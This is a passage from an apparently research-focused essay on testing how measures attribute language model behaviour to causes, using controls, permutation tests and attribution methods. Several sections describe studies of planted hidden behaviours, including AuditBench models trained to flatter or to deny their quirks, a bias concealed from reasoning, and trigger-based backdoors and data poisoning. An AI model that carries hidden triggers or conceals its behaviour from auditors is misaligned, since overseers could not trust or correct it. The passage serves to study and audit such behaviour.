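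Four graduate students rated 20 of the English scenarios for comparison. None of the 11 models differed significantly from the students in the rating format, but nine did in the written format. Eight of these endorsed the restrictions more than the students did, and Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed them less. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can seem to agree with people in a constrained test but diverge from them in ordinary use.

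Comparing none with nine exaggerates the difference, because both counts depend on statistical significance. Mistral Medium 3 was 0.39 points above the students in its ratings, which was not significant, but the smaller difference of 0.28 points in its written answers was. Each model also wrote five answers per scenario. If the significance tests treated those answers as independent, which Miller warns against, they overstated the evidence for the written differences.

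Comparing the two formats directly avoids both problems and doesn't need the students. The table shows average scores for six of the models, calculated from the published differences and the students' average of 2.86.

| Model | Rating | Written answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.00 | 2.26 | −0.74 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.95 | 2.63 | −0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 3.20 | 3.04 | −0.16 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.90 | 3.33 | +0.43 |
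| Mistral Large 2 | 3.00 | 3.48 | +0.48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.10 | 3.71 | +0.61 |

Over all 11 models, the average change was only +0.06 because increases and decreases nearly canceled out. But the models differed much more in their written answers, which ranged from 2.26 to 3.71, than in their ratings, which ranged from 2.90 to 3.25. If a company replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Mistral Large 2 and wanted to know whether its assistant had become more willing to accept restrictions on rights, it would find no change in the ratings but an increase of 1.22 points in the written answers.

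The main cause is probably a difference in the task. With one prompt, the model has to give an immediate verdict on a scale whose points are defined. With the other, it has to write an argument, and the scale is never mentioned. Once the model has begun to list objections, it may reject an action that it would have rated as neutral.

Judge error could contribute, but the available checks suggest it is not the main cause. On 100 written answers, GPT-4.1 chose the same category as one human annotator 80% of the time and as another 62% of the time. The two annotators agreed only 56% of the time, and nearly all the disagreements were by a single point. Still, 100 answers from six models are too few to rule out errors that favor one model over another.

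The comparison with people has another weakness. The students gave only ratings, so comparing them with the models' paragraphs changes both who is answering and what they have to do. People's answers can differ between the two formats. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) describes a sports fan who rates an event 10 out of 10 and then, asked to explain the rating, writes about the parking. Both answers can be sincere, because the fan rates the whole experience but writes about whatever incident comes to mind. To find out whether models' written answers differ from people's, researchers would need paragraphs from people too. They would also need more people, since the four students' average ratings ranged from 2.10 to 3.60.

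No general correction can convert ratings or forced choices into what a model would write. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, reviews earlier studies that disagree even about the direction of the difference between formats. In one, models' survey answers looked close to random once the researchers adjusted for the order and labels of the options. In another, cultural effects grew stronger without fixed options, and a third found fairly consistent answers across formats. Free text also lets a model avoid taking a side. In one small check, five of six written answers from GPT-4 favored neither of the two values offered, which a forced choice between them could not have shown.

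An analyst can separate the effect of the task from judge error by asking the model to write a paragraph and end it with a rating. If the judge's score for the paragraph differs from that rating, the task can't be the reason, because both describe the same response. The analyst can then compare that rating with one the model gives without writing a paragraph, to see how much writing out the reasons changes the rating.

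## Testing a measure on causes that are known

When two measures disagree about a driver, human labels can show whether a judge labeled the responses correctly, but not whether the driver influenced them. Whether it did is a matter of fact, even for a response like "Quit your job" that nobody can mark as right or wrong. If an analyst adds the user's opinion to a random half of the prompts, any systematic difference between the two sets of responses must come from the opinion.

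An analyst can test a measure by setting up a case in which a driver certainly has an effect, or certainly has none, and checking whether the measure gives the right result.

### Whether a driver matters and how much

One objection is that even when a cause is known, its effect has no single true size for a measure to recover. In the job-advice example, the polite greeting has an effect of 0 on encouragement and −0.25 on blunt encouragement, and both figures are correct.

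The objection is right that the size of a driver's effect depends on the readout, but whether the driver has any effect does not. A driver that leaves the distribution of responses unchanged has zero effect on every readout, so a real effect on any one readout proves that the driver changes the distribution.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained language models on text containing false facts and then checked 12 answers per condition. When the prompt asked for a city and the scoring rule matched the whole answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave the false answer once. When the prompt asked for a factual sentence, it gave the false answer 11 times. The original model and a model trained on truthful text never gave a false answer under either prompt. The false text was therefore the cause, but its measured effect was 8% in the first setup and 92% in the second.

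Rankings also depend on the readout, even without estimation error. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an image classifier simple enough that they could compute exactly how a small training step on each example would change its behavior. Ranking the examples by their effect on the loss gave a significantly different order from ranking them by their effect on the logit (the raw score for a class). Li and colleagues call this *specification mismatch*, and distinguish it from *approximation error*, an inaccurate estimate of an agreed quantity. A test with a known cause can detect approximation error only after the analyst has chosen the driver, the method of removing it and the readout.

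### Negative controls

A *negative control* is a comparison in which the driver has no effect. The simplest one uses two batches of responses to the same prompt. A significance test with a 5% threshold should report a difference in about 5% of such comparisons. In 200 comparisons, about 10 false alarms are expected, and 4 to 16 would be unremarkable. For a measure without a significance test, these comparisons show how large a score chance alone produces.

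The analyst needs to collect the two batches in the same way as in the real experiment. If one condition always runs on Monday and the other on Tuesday, a change to the online service can look like an effect of the prompt, and two control batches from the same afternoon won't reveal the problem. A negative control also can't show that a measure is useful, since a measure that always returned zero would pass.

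Another kind of negative control makes a trivial change, such as a paraphrase. In the 2024 version of their permutation test, Rauba and colleagues compared responses to a question with responses to paraphrases of it. At the 5% threshold, the test found a difference for 5% of the paraphrases with GPT-3.5, 15% with GPT-4, 25% with Llama-3.1-8B and 45% with MagicPrompt, a small model for writing image prompts.

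Rauba and colleagues interpret the higher figures as a lack of robustness in the weaker models. They may be right, because a paraphrase can change what a model writes. But this version of the test shuffled similarities that weren't independent, so it may also have produced false positives. The figures also vary between runs, with a standard deviation of 30 points for GPT-4. Comparing two batches of outputs from the same prompt would help separate these explanations, because any excess detections there must come from the test.

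### Positive controls

A *positive control* is a comparison in which the driver is known to have an effect. For example, the analyst can add "Recommend seeing a lawyer" to the prompt, read some responses to confirm that the model complied, and check whether the measure detects the change. The exhortation in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment was a positive control.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses positive controls to test a system that looks for biases that models don't mention in their reasoning. In one version, the system prompt tells the model to let a feature such as the applicant's gender influence its loan decisions while hiding this from its written reasoning. In another, the model has to state the bias openly. The system should report the hidden bias but not the open one.

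#### Several causes at once

A control with one strong cause may be too easy. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) planted code words, such as "velvet", that made a model choose the option "immediate". When there was only one code word, deleting it lowered the probability of that option from about 0.98 to less than 0.01. All four importance methods tested ranked the code word first every time.

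The results were worse with three code words, any one of which was enough to trigger the choice. On average, code words made up only 64% of the top three words under leave-one-out and 57% under LIME. For leave-one-out, the cause is the redundancy problem described earlier. When two code words had to appear together, leave-one-out found both every time.

Leave-one-out gives each redundant code word a score near zero, which correctly describes the effect of deleting that word and leaving the others. Counting these scores as errors assumes that each word is a cause. The test shows only that leave-one-out is a poor way to find every word that could trigger the choice.

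#### Effects of a chosen size

Testing a measure on strong instructions also doesn't show whether it can detect weak drivers. An analyst can create a weaker effect by mixing responses. Suppose an instruction raises the share of responses that mention a lawyer from 10% to 90%. In a batch of 90 ordinary responses and 10 written under the instruction, 18% will mention a lawyer on average, an effect of 8 points. Every other readout also shifts by a tenth of the instruction's full effect. Repeating this with different proportions of instructed responses shows how small an effect the measure can reliably detect.

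Mixed batches are a limited test because they contain a few very different responses, whereas a real driver may change every response slightly. A measure could detect one pattern well and the other poorly.

### Detection rates of the permutation test

In the 2025 version of their test, Rauba and colleagues used both kinds of control. They asked models for advice on preventing heart disease in invented patients, based on British medical guidelines. Target changes, such as a cholesterol level that puts the patient in another risk group, should affect the advice, while control changes, such as a different name, should not.

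The *false-positive rate* is the share of control changes that the test flags, and the *true-positive rate* is the share of target changes that it flags. A looser significance threshold raises both. The table gives the true-positive rate that Rauba and colleagues report at each false-positive rate.

| Model | 1% false positives allowed | 5% allowed | 20% allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2% | 23% | 34% |
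| Phi-3-mini | 5% | 15% | 35% |
| SmolLM-135M | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 9% | 35% |
| MagicPrompt | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| GPT-2 | 1% | 6% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1% | 4% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 2% | 42% |

These rates are low. Flagging changes at random would give a true-positive rate equal to the false-positive rate, and GPT-3.5's true-positive rate was slightly below that at the 5% and 20% levels. Even for Mistral-7B, the test missed 77% of the target changes at the 5% level. The *AUC* is the probability that a random target change gets a lower p-value than a random control change, so chance is 0.50. It was 0.65 for Mistral-7B, 0.56 for Phi-3-mini and 0.43 for MagicPrompt.

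The medical guidelines determine which changes count as targets, so not every miss is an error by the test. If a model ignores cholesterol, its advice stays the same when cholesterol changes. The test correctly finds no difference, but the study records a miss. The study also records a false positive when the test correctly detects that a model gives different advice to patients with different names.

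Rauba and colleagues chose these definitions to help users find a model that responds to the right information. The rates therefore depend on both how well a model follows the guidelines and how well the test detects changes. To measure only the test's sensitivity, an analyst could use pairs of batches from the same prompt as controls and mixed batches as targets.

### Models with planted behaviors

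Researchers can also plant a cause in the model itself. They train it to behave in a known way, then check whether an auditing method finds the behavior. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the animals biologists use to study disease.

Researchers first have to check that the training worked. *How to train your model organism* (2026) warns that a high rate of the target behavior isn't enough, because the model may behave that way all the time. Suppose they train a model to praise work only when the user is an employee of a certain company. If it praises 95% of the employees' work, the training seems successful. But if it also praises 90% of everyone else's, the user's employer raises the rate of praise by only 5 percentage points. Measuring the behavior both with and without the trigger reveals this.

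#### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behavior, they trained two models on conversations that demonstrated it and two on documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit the behavior. Every model showed its behavior more often than the original Llama did.

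The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. At the end of each run, the agent listed ten guesses, and a judge model counted the run as a success if any of them described the planted behavior. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool available in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
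| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a given opening, with openings from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

Detecting one of the behaviors is close to the problem of finding a driver. The model gives only positive feedback to users who are Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this through chat alone. When it could have the model write users' messages, the model wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested that detail and found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

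The tools' rankings depend on how the researchers planted the behavior. Having the model continue raw text worked in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training against confessions, probably because the task resembles their training. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confessions, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group better resembles a model that developed a hidden behavior by accident, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of planted behavior.

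AuditBench also provides little information about false alarms, because an agent can make nine wrong guesses out of ten and still succeed. Some guesses scored as wrong may be right, since Llama had quirks of its own before the training. Running the agent on the original Llama would show how often ten guesses include one of the planted behaviors by chance.

#### Causes inside the model

Researchers can also use a planted behavior to test importance scores for internal activations. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with a hidden trigger that made them answer in French. The scores came from gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change, so the researchers also removed or amplified features. Some features in the late layers scored high because they contributed to the French output, but changing them did not control the behavior.

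### Planted training examples

Researchers can also plant training documents that drive a behavior. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on science questions after adding examples that paired a trigger with a wrong answer in certain contexts. They also added harmless examples that paired the same trigger with a correct answer in other contexts. The fine-tuned model gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of the prompts meant to elicit it, and stayed about 94% accurate on the control prompts.

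An importance method should rank the harmful examples above all others. The table shows how well TracIn ranked them with each of four readouts. TracIn uses gradients from several stages of training to estimate how much each example changed the readout. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and was 0.105 for a random one.

| Readout | TracIn's score |
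|---|---|
| Logit of the answer token | 0.872 |
| Margin of that token over the best competing answer | 0.782 |
| Average loss over the whole response | 0.481 |
| Average loss over the explanation | 0.104 |

The planted trigger affected only the answer, a small part of the response, so averaging over all tokens diluted the signal. In another experiment, Li and colleagues planted examples with mismatched explanations, and a different readout worked best. A related gradient method scored 0.596 with the loss on the explanation and 0.242 with the answer margin. A readout's success with one planted cause is therefore weak evidence that it will work for another.

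Li and colleagues also removed the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest using the answer logit. Without them, the model gave the planted wrong answer only about 5% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. This removal test is stronger evidence than the ranking because it measures the model's answers.

### Retraining without the influential documents

For ordinary text, nobody plants the causes, but researchers can still test directly whether documents mattered by removing them and retraining the model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) removed every document that annotators had marked as a source for 50 facts. After retraining, accuracy on those facts fell by only 9 points. The documents that mattered were mostly different ones, including some from which the model learned the general pattern of an answer.

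In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) applied retraining to open-ended text. Their method, DABGO, starts with a text the model generated. It trains one copy of the model for ten steps to make this text more likely and another for ten steps to make it less likely. It then computes the loss of every training passage under both copies and ranks the passages by the size of the difference. This relies on the assumption that if learning the generated text changes the model's loss on a passage, learning that passage also affected the generated text.

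The retraining test used a small GPT-2-style model trained on books from Project Gutenberg. For each of four generated texts, the researchers removed the 20, 50 or 100 training passages that each method ranked highest, then retrained the model from scratch. The retrained model had a higher loss on the generated texts when the removed passages were chosen by DABGO than when they were chosen by three rival methods, which used shared words, embeddings and gradients.

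This supports DABGO's rankings, but the loss here is the negative average log-probability per token, so the test is another form of rescoring. The retrained model might still write a similar story in other words. DABGO also uses losses to select passages, while two of the methods compared with it use shared words or embeddings, so the readout may favor DABGO. Researchers could test whether the passages affected the model's writing by generating new texts from each retrained model and comparing their topic or style.

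Retraining also needs negative controls. Two training runs can give different losses because they use different random numbers, so it helps to retrain several times with the same number of randomly chosen passages removed. Removing important documents can also damage the model more broadly. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, the methods that caused larger drops in accuracy on the target facts also lowered accuracy on other facts. Checking the loss on unrelated texts would show whether the damage extends beyond the target.

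Retraining large models takes too much compute, so Berdoz and colleagues mostly rely on a test that needs less. They train the existing model on the selected passages for one more step and measure how much the probability of the generated text changes, ignoring the sign. On the Gutenberg books, 20 random passages changed it by 43% on average, and DABGO's top 20 changed it by 471%. The random passages are a useful negative control, because a change of 43% might otherwise look impressive. But because it ignores the sign, the test can't distinguish passages that make the text more likely from passages that make it less likely.

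### When two checks disagree

Importance scores for a prompt often come with two standard checks. *Completeness* requires the scores to add up to the total change in the model's output between an empty baseline $x_0$ and the real input $x$:

$$\sum_i A_i = f(x) - f(x_0)$$

Here $A_i$ is the score of token $i$. *Perturbation tests* are the deletion tests described earlier and versions that add tokens to an empty input, starting with the highest-ranked.

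Nguyen found that the same scores can pass one of the two checks and fail the other. The scores came from Integrated Gradients, which should satisfy completeness if the output changes smoothly along its path. OLMoE, the model in the test, sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and the choice can switch abruptly along the path. The gradients miss the resulting jumps in the output. With 200 steps along the path, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the total change in output was 47% of that change. When Nguyen kept the choice of subnetworks fixed, the gap fell to 17%.

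The original scores did poorly on completeness, but their ranking did well on the perturbation tests. Besides the 91% success rate for deletion, it beat random orders for 78% of the tokens when Nguyen added input tokens instead. The size of the gap only weakly predicted performance on these tests, with rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22.

Suppose the output changes by 4, and accurate scores for three tokens are 2.5, 1 and 0.5. Doubling the scores gives 5, 2 and 1, which fail completeness because they add up to 8, but the order and the result of any perturbation test stay the same. Reversing the accurate scores gives 0.5, 1 and 2.5, which satisfy completeness but rank the least important token first.

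The right check therefore depends on how someone will use the scores. The scores must add up correctly to support a statement such as "this sentence accounts for 40% of the change," but a good ranking is enough for choosing which sentence to delete first. A ranking that beats a random order may still be far from the best possible one.

Nguyen argues that a perturbation test should use the same score and keep the same things fixed as the method it evaluates. If the method explains the log-probability of a stored response, the test should rescore that response, because generating a new one would measure something different. Such a test can reveal approximation error, but it can't reveal a poor choice of readout, a limit it shares with the circular tests described earlier.
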